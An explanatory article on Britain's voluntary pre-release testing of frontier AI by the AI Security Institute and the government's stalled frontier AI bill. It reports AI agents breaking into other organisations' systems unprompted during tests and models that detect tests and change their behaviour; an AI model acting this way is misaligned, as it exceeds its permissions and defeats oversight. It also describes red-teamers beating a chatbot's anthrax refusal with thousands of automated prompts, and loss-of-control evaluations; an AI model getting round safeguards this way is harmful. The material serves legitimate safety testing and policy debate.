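# The UK's August 2026 signal that it may regulate frontier AI if voluntary testing fails

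## How Britain tests frontier AI without a law requiring it

On 3 August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced AI models if voluntary testing before release no longer did enough to protect the public. No British law requires that testing. Companies have agreed to let a government laboratory examine their models, and any of them can stop.

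Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models can do many kinds of work, and developers find out which ones largely by trying them after training on large amounts of text and code. The skill that lets a model repair a bank's software may also let it break into the bank's systems. Many models now also work as AI agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

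The AI Security Institute (AISI) does the testing. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is a research body, not a regulator. *Our First Year*, a 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, gave one reason for governments to take an interest: companies develop a model in one country, and people then use it all over the world. Testing before release leaves time to fix a weakness, or to warn the people who defend hospitals and power grids, before anyone who wants to misuse the model has it.

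In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

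### What the testers look for

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by testing it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, The New York Times reported.

The main concern with chemical and biological weapons is whether a model gives real help to someone who lacks the training. AISI can study this with what Ilott and Leung called human uplift studies. Researchers give volunteers, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, a task related to a potential harm and measure whether those with access to the model do better than those without it. AISI also uses automated tests that ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly, and has specialists in a given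 threat probe it at length. Ilott and Leung acknowledged that no single test is enough.

Loss of control is a different risk because it doesn't require a malicious user. On its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the question as how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people and otherwise escape attempts to control them. The tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* are simplified versions of the real thing, such as a cut-down exercise in self-replication, so a high score is a warning but falls some way short of proof. AISI also studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour during them, which would make test results poor evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere.

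AISI also tests safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Its red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, tries to get past them. Reporters from The New York Times watched the team ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after the team ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The newspaper reported that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. Even if the team failed to break a model's safeguards, another team, or the same one with more time or access, might succeed.

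### From Bletchley to the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. The government had almost nobody who could check what they told him. The investor Ian Hogarth, who arrived in June 2023 to lead the new effort, wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he started.

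In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and announced the institute there. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries also agreed with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. British pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, is based on this second agreement, a political promise that created no legal duty.

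AISI had tested one unreleased frontier model by spring 2024. Progress was so slow that on 28 May the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News.

That same month Britain and South Korea held a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Governments agreed that models should not have certain abilities without suitable protections. They named helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight, but left the exact thresholds for later. Under the commitments, each company would judge its own risks, and nobody gained the power to punish a company that judged badly.

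By November 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had evaluated 16 models, and the government was planning to put it on a statutory footing, with powers and duties set by an Act of Parliament. On 14 February 2025 the government instead renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. A ministerial letter to the UK Parliament set out a partnership with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and continued work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. Ministers also promised that AISI would test models from any country, open or closed. Anybody can download an open model's files, so AISI needs no one's permission to examine it once it is out. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and moved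 AISI to the Cabinet Office.

In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff at AISI, up from about 30 in May 2024. AISI's website listed its budget in June 2026 as £66 million a year, and The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Pay is a weakness, since AISI staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 and many have turned down far more from AI companies.

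DSIT said in July 2026 that AISI had tested "more than 30" models, but Narayan had already given Parliament a figure of over 30 in October 2025, in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI kept testing in between, so the true number is probably higher. Both figures also include tests done before and after release, so neither shows how many models AISI tested before release.

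### A voluntary test, step by step

Testing begins when a developer decides to give AISI access to a model. AISI has access agreements with the major companies, but DSIT announced them without giving their terms. The public record has no general answer on how early a company must hand over a model, for how long, or whether it can refuse one model and submit the next. The account below relies on what officials, ministers and the companies have said about particular cases.

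Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reported AISI's director as saying that companies take part because they want to know about dangers in their software. They get a skilled attack team and, through it, some of the expertise of the British security services. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company. The exceptions mattered more by the autumn, when Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested first.

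The company then decides what AISI may see. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* described joint work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the testers "deep system access", more than a paying customer would have. Accounts differ on how deep this access goes. AISI's website mentions privileged access to the companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies explain their safety work but not their training methods, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the terms of access.

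The version AISI tests is also not always the one people end up using, because developers keep adjusting a model's safeguards until shortly before release. The MP Charlie Maynard pressed Narayan on this on 8 July 2026, in a hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, called its evaluations "pretty full" and offered the committee more detail. They were partly addressing different questions, since AISI can run many tests on a model and still not know whether the final fixes to its safeguards worked.

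After testing, AISI gives the developer its findings and recommends changes. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times. In the better cases, AISI attacks the model and the developer fixes it over several rounds. The developer decides what to do with the advice, including whether to delay a launch to act on it.

Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI also passes what it learns to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that they can protect critical infrastructure against attacks that a new model makes easier. This helps even when a developer ignores every recommendation, provided that AISI saw the model in time.

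The public sees the least of the test results. Some appear in the safety documents that developers publish alongside a new model, and some in AISI's own papers. In December 2025 AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of testing. AISI has a decent reason to withhold much of the rest, because a precise account of how to extract a weapon recipe is itself dangerous. But the secrecy means that outsiders can seldom compare what AISI told a company with what the company then did. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe.

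### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot require companies to provide their models for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation would change this. Goodwill can fail for reasons that have little to do with AISI or the companies. In the paper's example, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access took 17 days to return.

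It also cannot stop a release, fine anyone or order a developer to fix a fault. At the July hearing, Maynard told Narayan that Britain could not prevent the release of these models. "We cannot stop those models," the minister agreed, adding that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange a month earlier in which a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both before launch. Testers find weaknesses in every model, as AISI's record shows, and Anthropic may have fixed these before launch. If it had not, though, AISI could have done nothing except say so.

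### Regulators for uses, none for models

Britain regulates AI by field. The previous government drew up five principles (roughly, safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to redress) and, as Professional Security's *MPs on AI* recounts, asked existing regulators to apply them in their own areas instead of creating a new AI regulator. Labour kept that arrangement. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists the main areas of law involved: data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

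This makes good sense for everyday uses of AI. If a bank's software turns down loan applicants because of their race, equality law applies to the bank whether the software contains a frontier model or a spreadsheet. If shops use pricing algorithms to collude, competition law applies to the shops. Some of these regulators have strong enforcement powers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue under the Online Safety Act.

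There are doubts about how well this works. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), Narayan set out the protections against discrimination. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge for the job.

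More money would not make any of these regulators responsible for AI models themselves, and nobody has the job of asking whether a model should be released. Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a model that can break into most corporate networks. The data protection regulator has no personal data to ask about yet, and Ofcom has no online service to inspect. The criminal law applies to whoever later uses the model to break in. Each regulator acts when a model is used in its own field, and an unreleased model has no users outside the company that made it.

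Much of this emerged in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, questioned Narayan during the inquiry for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). She asked which regulators could block an AI system before its deployment. His main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions on decisions that machines make about people and so again regulates a use of AI. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after release. He named one law that applies directly to developers, which imposes criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material. Chakrabarti observed that Britain has no prior approval system for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that AISI provided the understanding before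 release that regulators did not.

The sector system therefore depends on AISI to cover the period before release, and AISI depends on companies to give it access to their models. The government usually says that regulators should police "the vast majority" of AI at the point of use. That leaves out some AI, and frontier models are the obvious candidates. By September 2026 a government spokesperson had told Business Quarter that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". Labour had reached much the same view before it took office and had promised a law.

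## The frontier AI law promised in 2024 and not delivered

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised, without conditions, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. In the same sentence, the party promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had described the plan while in opposition. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, by another law firm, Harbottle & Lewis, links the pledge to his remarks at London Tech Week that June. He noted that the existing code was voluntary and said Labour would make it statutory and require frontier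 companies to release their safety data.

The then Conservative government's position was much closer to the one Narayan took in August 2026. In February 2024 ministers said they would consider binding requirements for the companies building the most powerful systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. They accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities. In May, five weeks before the election, the Commons science committee asked what would trigger a decision to legislate. It wanted the government to consider criteria such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also wanted the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether AI had met those criteria.

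Labour won the election, and on 17 July 2024 the King read out the new government's plans for legislation. He said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on those working to ...". This covered the same companies as the manifesto, but the commitment was looser, since a government can seek to establish something and fail. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names bills in brackets after other promises, including the Employment Rights Bill in the sentence just before the one on AI, but it names no AI bill. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had predicted one. The briefing notes issued with the speech did not indicate what the law would contain.

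### Two years of postponement

Nine days later Kyle said the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its proposals. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney was still waiting for it when she wrote *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* for PoliticsHome in September 2025.

Ministers published no draft of the bill, so outsiders know its contents only from press reports. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute summarised these as two measures, one to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and one to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. An earlier government had planned similar independence for its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation but never granted it. According to a later report, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, companies would have had to provide their models to AISI for testing.

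*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kyle said in November 2024 he would bring in the legislation within the next year. Some expected the bill before Christmas. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that three Labour sources said in February 2025 it would wait until at least the summer. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, had understood that the bill was coming soon. Her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether it had not appeared because of American criticism of European regulation. DSIT told The Guardian that it was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course".

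By June 2025 Kyle had replaced the narrow bill with plans for a wider one that would also cover copyright, and had put it off to the next session of Parliament, a delay of at least a year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. That summer Vallance said the government remained committed to AI legislation. Olney compared his statement with one Kyle had made in July 2024, and the wording was identical. When she asked in a written question for the date of the consultation, the answer described departments' work with regulators but gave no date. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the department in September.

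On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second Commons chamber for debates without a vote. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked the government to commit to a bill and give a timeline. She also asked whether the bill would require evaluations of frontier models before release, and said she did not fully share the government's view that companies were keeping to their international agreements. Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation". According to Parallel Parliament, he promised to keep MPs informed about the timing of "any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation". Kyle's consultation, which had been due "shortly" sixteen months earlier, was now only a possibility.

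The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included 37 bills but nothing on frontier AI. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous after the government's repeated commitments. One of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would make it easier to try out new AI products. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), it would give a legal basis to "sandboxes", in which the government temporarily relaxes existing rules so that businesses can test products in real settings.

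Parliament had just legislated on AI through the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Act made it a crime to make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. Creating fake intimate images of an adult was already an offence. The government had made substantial progress on its manifesto promise to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, but it had not even opened a consultation on the promise, made in the same sentence, to regulate frontier developers.

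Work on testing had continued out of public view. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Keir Starmer had explored making pre-release testing compulsory, but that the work lapsed in his last months as prime minister. It had therefore already lapsed by the time Narayan spoke to Reuters.

### The department behind the bill disappears

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists where DSIT's work went. The business department took science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department took telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which runs public services online, and combined the government's online safety powers. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, in an office serving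 the prime minister and cabinet, would direct the overall strategy and pursue AI's benefits for growth and public services.

The government argued that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and that technology policy should sit in the departments where it can do most good. A Labour source told the Financial Times that DSIT had "not been firing on all cylinders", according to Ingham (2026) in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*. Some outsiders agreed that the department had problems. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank, listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies. The AI bill would be a fair example of that slow progress.

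Matt Clifford, who had been Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, criticised the planned reorganisation before Burnham confirmed it. "This would be a big mistake," he wrote. He thought it would take up the time of the most senior science and technology officials when the country needed them to work on policy. Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, gave Burnham similar warnings.

This kind of delay began at once. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. On 3 August, the day of Narayan's remarks to Reuters, Onwurah warned that the departments inheriting DSIT's work might lack the capacity for it (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). The next day, Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo,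 say MPs* reported her committee's complaint that the government had still not announced which minister was responsible for what, two weeks after the abolition.

Clifford's objection should weaken as officials settle into their new departments. Splitting up AI policy is a more lasting problem. According to Ball, the business department would oversee frontier and emerging technologies, while the unit around the prime minister would have AISI and the taskforce. A testing law would need both the people who test frontier models and the people in charge of frontier technology policy, and they would work in different parts of government. Supporters of the change say it could eventually join up technology policy across government (Howse and Figueiredo, 2026, *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*).

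In the reorganisation, Burnham promoted Narayan to minister of state for AI, with the right to attend cabinet but not as a full member. Penketh explains in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the post is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop regretted that an AI minister who could have had one department behind him now had duties in two. Ball was also unsure how much of the AI work Narayan would run from day to day. Narayan could argue for a bill in cabinet but had no department of his own to draft it.

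### Why the bill never came

Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, and this explanation for the delay got the most attention. The sources were anonymous and no minister gave this reason in public, but they came from the governing party and the timing fits. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, used a summit in Paris to attack Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration on AI. The report that the bill would slip to the summer came out the same month. The explanation fits less well with the delay in 2024, because Kyle had promised his consultation in July and it had still not opened when Donald Trump won the American election in November.

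Growth is the explanation closest to what the government itself said. DSIT told The Guardian that it was refining its proposals so that they would "incentivise innovation and investment", and Starmer's AI plan of January 2025 had put innovation first. This explanation is hard to separate from the American one, because much of the investment that ministers feared losing was American. There is little evidence that a narrow bill would have done much economic harm. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in rolling out AI at more than £150 billion. But that figure is for a delay across the whole economy, and the bill would only have required a handful of companies to accept tests that most of them had already agreed to.

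Copyright better explains the second postponement. AI developers and the creative industries disagree about whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without a licence. Once Kyle had put safety and copyright in the same bill, neither could proceed until ministers settled that dispute, and they didn't. In spring 2026 the government said it "no longer has a preferred option" and would not change copyright law until it was confident of the result. The government had partly created this obstacle itself, since the original bill had not needed a copyright policy.

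Copyright later became an argument against a bill. At Labour's 2026 conference Narayan said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated English law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but that is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't apply to models that American companies train in the US and then offer in Britain, which are most of what AISI is there to test.

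Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. The Conservatives could reasonably cite it in May 2024, with an election weeks away. But Labour had room for 37 bills in 2026 and had just passed new offences on AI image tools. Its frontier AI bill was repeatedly delayed because ministers had not finished it.

The bill may also have been hard to write. The Tony Blair Institute had urged ministers not to rush, because experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how to test for them, and because some of the voluntary commitments would be hard to turn into legal duties. Although these are good reasons to draft slowly, they are poor reasons for failing to consult, since governments normally use consultations to work through such questions.

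Ministerial turnover probably hurt the bill most at the end. Kendall left the government on 20 July 2026, ten months after taking over from Kyle (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Vallance resigned for personal reasons in the same reshuffle. Starmer had gone too, so few of the ministers who had promised the bill were left to deliver it. But Kyle had already postponed it twice during his fourteen months in charge.

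Most likely, worry about American investment and goodwill stopped the narrow bill early in 2025, the copyright dispute delayed its replacement, and the change of prime minister ended what remained of the plan. Ministers never had to announce that they were abandoning the pledge, because they could keep saying that they were committed to legislation, and later that they did not speculate about it.

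A manifesto commitment backed by a King's Speech and a minister's own deadline did not produce a law, so a promise to consider one under certain conditions deserves even less confidence. Anyone could see by the end of 2025 that Kyle had missed his deadline. The new promise has no deadline, and it applies only if someone in government decides that voluntary testing has stopped working.

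## What the AI minister said in August 2026, and what it committed the government to

Even that condition is mostly a reporter's wording. Paul Sandle of Reuters attributed it to Narayan in the opening of his article but did not put it in quotation marks, and none of the minister's quotes in the article mention voluntary testing failing.

### The interview of 3 August

Sandle quoted one sentence from Narayan about regulation: "If the right mechanism and lever changes in time" and regulation looks like "a way that helps us do that", then "of course, we will look at it". The article doesn't include the question or anything Narayan said just before, so it is unclear what "that" refers to. He probably meant protecting the public, which Sandle reported elsewhere in the article as the government's priority.

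The summary and the quotation give different conditions for considering regulation. In Sandle's summary, the government would consider it if voluntary testing stopped protecting people. In the quotation, Narayan said the government would look at regulation once that seemed the better tool. Ministers could reach that view without any failure of testing, for example if the United States passed a law that Britain wanted to match. Even after a bad failure, they might prefer to spend more on cyber defence. The summary may fairly reflect what Narayan said at greater length, but anyone who wants to hold him to its condition is relying on a paraphrase.

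Either version commits the government to very little. The article contains no trigger for a review, no threshold such as a number of untested models, no timetable and no bill. Kyle had at least set a deadline. The article also leaves open what regulating advanced AI models would involve. It could mean compulsory testing, a duty to report accidents or a licence to operate.

Narayan also didn't say who would decide whether voluntary testing had failed. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists AISI among his responsibilities, so he is both the minister in charge of the testing and the one best placed to say that it had failed.

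Most of his other remarks defended the existing system. He said that AISI's access gave Britain insight into frontier development and that only the United States had anything similar, which he called "really, really unique". He wanted to focus on outcomes instead of "obsessing only with the mechanism".

Sandle reported this alongside recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. AISI had detected an incident in its own testing on 28 July but did not publish its *Incident Report* until the day after the interview. The article quotes nothing from Narayan about the incidents, although the timing makes his remark look like a response to them. He had already said much the same on 8 July, thirteen days before OpenAI's disclosure, when he told MPs he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for testing and that it "might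 be a helpful improvement" at some point.

### How the press and law firms reported it

Reuters was fairly careful in its headline, which the law firm TLT (2026) gives in a newsletter as "Britain says it is open to AI regulation if voluntary safeguards fall short". The main exaggeration is "Britain says", which makes one minister's answer in an interview sound like an agreed government position.

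The trade press made the remark more specific. IT Pro's *Reports* said that Britain could consider "strict AI regulation" and that Narayan would consider rules "to force testing before deployment". McCann's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (2026) also said that he would consider requiring such tests. The Reuters article doesn't say that regulation would be strict or would make testing compulsory. Compulsory testing was a reasonable guess, since Narayan was discussing testing, but it turned an open-ended answer into a proposal. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed compulsory testing. Readers of the trade press could reasonably have seen this as a U-turn, although Narayan's quoted words did not propose compulsory testing.

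eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) says that Britain had announced no compulsory testing and had not committed to replacing the voluntary system, although its headline implies that officials were already working on a law. According to The Guardian's later report, the only known work on the idea had lapsed under Starmer. eWEEK also draws on Narayan's July evidence to MPs, which explains his position much better than the interview does.

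TLT headed its item "Regulate if we must" and said that the minister had put frontier models "on notice", although Narayan had set no requirements or deadline. The same newsletter reports firmer remarks he made to the Financial Times, that the government would use regulation to deal with "material risks" to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. TLT thought he had hinted at a law to stop the sale of important AI companies to foreign buyers. These remarks show that Narayan had no general objection to legislating on AI, but they concern industrial policy more than model testing, so they are weak grounds for expecting a safety law.

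Another legal news service, Out-Law, covered AISI's incident in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* without mentioning Narayan. The omission was defensible because Out-Law's readers are companies and their lawyers, and his remark gave them nothing to comply with.

The remark could still have had some effect. Adam Holtby, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told McCann that many vendors treated Britain as a market with few obstacles and asked whether this would now change. He expected business customers to start asking vendors how they control their AI agents "long before Parliament asks them through statute".

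### The argument for voluntary access

Narayan gave his reasons at the July hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, when he was still a junior minister at DSIT. Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. He overstated the problem by adding that AISI was therefore not testing any models. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and argued that Britain should be slow to change a system that had achieved this.

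He began by saying that the outcome matters more than the mechanism. That is hard to dispute as a principle, since an agreement that companies keep is more useful than a law they evade. But the outcome he chose was for Britain to be "pretty much the best place in the world" for checking models and their risks before deployment, so that it could reduce the harm. That goal is partly a ranking of countries, and because hardly any other government sees the models early, Britain could come first while its public remained badly protected. Protecting the public, the priority he gave Reuters in August, is a more demanding standard. The mechanism also affects how long an outcome lasts, because a voluntary system and a legal one may produce the same access this year and differ only when a company refuses access.

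He also said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States gets models before release because a statute requires it. American access is voluntary too. Under the framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, companies can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days with the most advanced models before release, TLT reports. The European Commission was planning to expand its ability to assess models before they reached the market, but in July Narayan's critics had no established statutory system to point to. This is weak evidence against a law, however, because it mostly shows that governments had barely tried one.

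Narayan then attributed Britain's access, which others lacked, to "state capacity", meaning that companies work with AISI because it is good at testing. This has decent support. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that AISI had earned its reputation as the world's foremost independent evaluator of frontier AI security, even though he was writing about AISI's own testing incident. Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos also supports Narayan's explanation.

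AISI's skill gives companies a reason to want its help, but they may not be free to accept it. At the same hearing the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models "in recent weeks", and Narayan did not dispute it. In a June debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords had warned that access to American models might be restricted and that "it will happen again". The peer had an interest in the matter as an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, which wanted Britain to build its own model, but the warning proved accurate. By late September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get the two companies' next releases.

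Maynard's main objection was that Britain was relying on the "good graces of the Americans", and nobody knew what Trump would do the next day. Narayan largely accepted this. He called Britain's ability to get the models "very tenuous" and blamed 15 years of failure by the British state and technology sector. He proposed to build bargaining power by securing enough computer chips, buying them from more suppliers and developing British products in chosen areas, and hoped this would give Britain much more leverage within five years. But he had said earlier in the hearing that the government was not trying to spend huge sums on a frontier language model. Even if his plan works, AISI will still depend on foreign companies for most of the models it needs to test.

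He presented those companies' cooperation as an achievement because none of them is in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". This is too sweeping for Google DeepMind, one of the three he had just named. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as London-based, although an American company owns it. Britain could also require testing of any model offered to British customers, wherever the company is based. The EU's transparency rules for AI, which took effect the day before the Reuters interview, already apply to companies anywhere in the world if their systems' output is meant for use in the EU. A company's location is less of an obstacle than the risk that it would decide the British market was not worth the trouble. Reynolds raised a similar objection in December.

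Narayan therefore concluded that anyone proposing a different mechanism must show that it would produce a better outcome. "What is the rationale for switching," he asked Maynard. It is sensible to ask for good reasons before changing an arrangement that works, but this demand is very hard to meet if, as he also said, no other country has a statutory system. If nobody has tried one, nobody can produce evidence that it works better, and the voluntary system stays in place by default.

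The word "switching" also implies that Britain must choose between a skilled laboratory and a law. According to press reports, Labour planned in 2024 to have both. Such a law would leave AISI's staff and methods in place and matter mainly when a developer refused to cooperate. The best reply is that a legal duty could also change how cooperative companies behave. A company that now gives AISI deep access to its systems might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers check every request. Neither side has much evidence on this, and it is probably the most important question Narayan's argument leaves open.

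Maynard finally pressed Narayan on what AISI could do about a dangerous model, quoting a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned that without government intervention AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Narayan called this a low-probability scenario but said he took it very seriously. He conceded that Britain could not stop a release, and argued that trying to stop models was not a promising approach. Chinese developers, he said, were openly releasing very capable models "over which we have no statutory ambit". He argued that Britain therefore had to make its infrastructure and institutions harder to damage instead of hoping to contain the technology. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he made a similar case in September.

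He is right that no British order could recall a model once people around the world had downloaded it. This is a good argument against a law meant to contain models permanently, but a weaker one against a law meant to delay their release, which would give the people who protect critical infrastructure longer to act on AISI's warnings. Chinese models are just as much of a problem for the voluntary system, since the early access Narayan described covers only Western companies. Chinese models are therefore a reason to invest in resilience under either system.

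### Four things that failure could mean

On 4 September the MP Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether the companies' commitments "remain sufficient" or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents and the government's response (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He listed £115 million for work on biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, a bill to strengthen the cyber defences of critical services, and a possible tightening of security guidance for autonomous systems. None of these measures would require developers to submit models for testing. He also said that existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, which suggests he saw them as security lapses rather than as evidence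 against voluntary testing.

Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He ruled nothing out, but he still did not say what would trigger intervention.

The government has therefore never defined failure. The meanings in the table below are an analysis of what the word could cover, not government policy. They are listed separately because each would call for a different law.

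| Meaning of failure | What happens | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Access refused | AISI does not get a frontier model before its release | A duty to submit models, with a penalty for refusing |
| Access too short or incomplete | AISI gets the model too late, or not in the form that people will use | A minimum testing period and a duty to supply the final version |
| Danger found, model released anyway | AISI reports a serious danger and the developer launches without fixing it | A power to delay a release or order a fix |
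| Harm despite testing | A model that AISI has tested causes serious harm, or helps someone cause it | Depends on the cause: perhaps better tests, or duties that continue after release |

Refused access is the easiest failure to recognise, since AISI either had the model before release or did not. Ministers would still have to decide how many refusals are too many. In August Narayan was content with access to "almost" every Western frontier model, so he evidently did not count one missing model as a failure of voluntary testing. The reason for a refusal also matters. A fine might change the mind of a company that found testing inconvenient. It would do less if the American government had asked the company to wait, because the company would then have to displease one government or the other.

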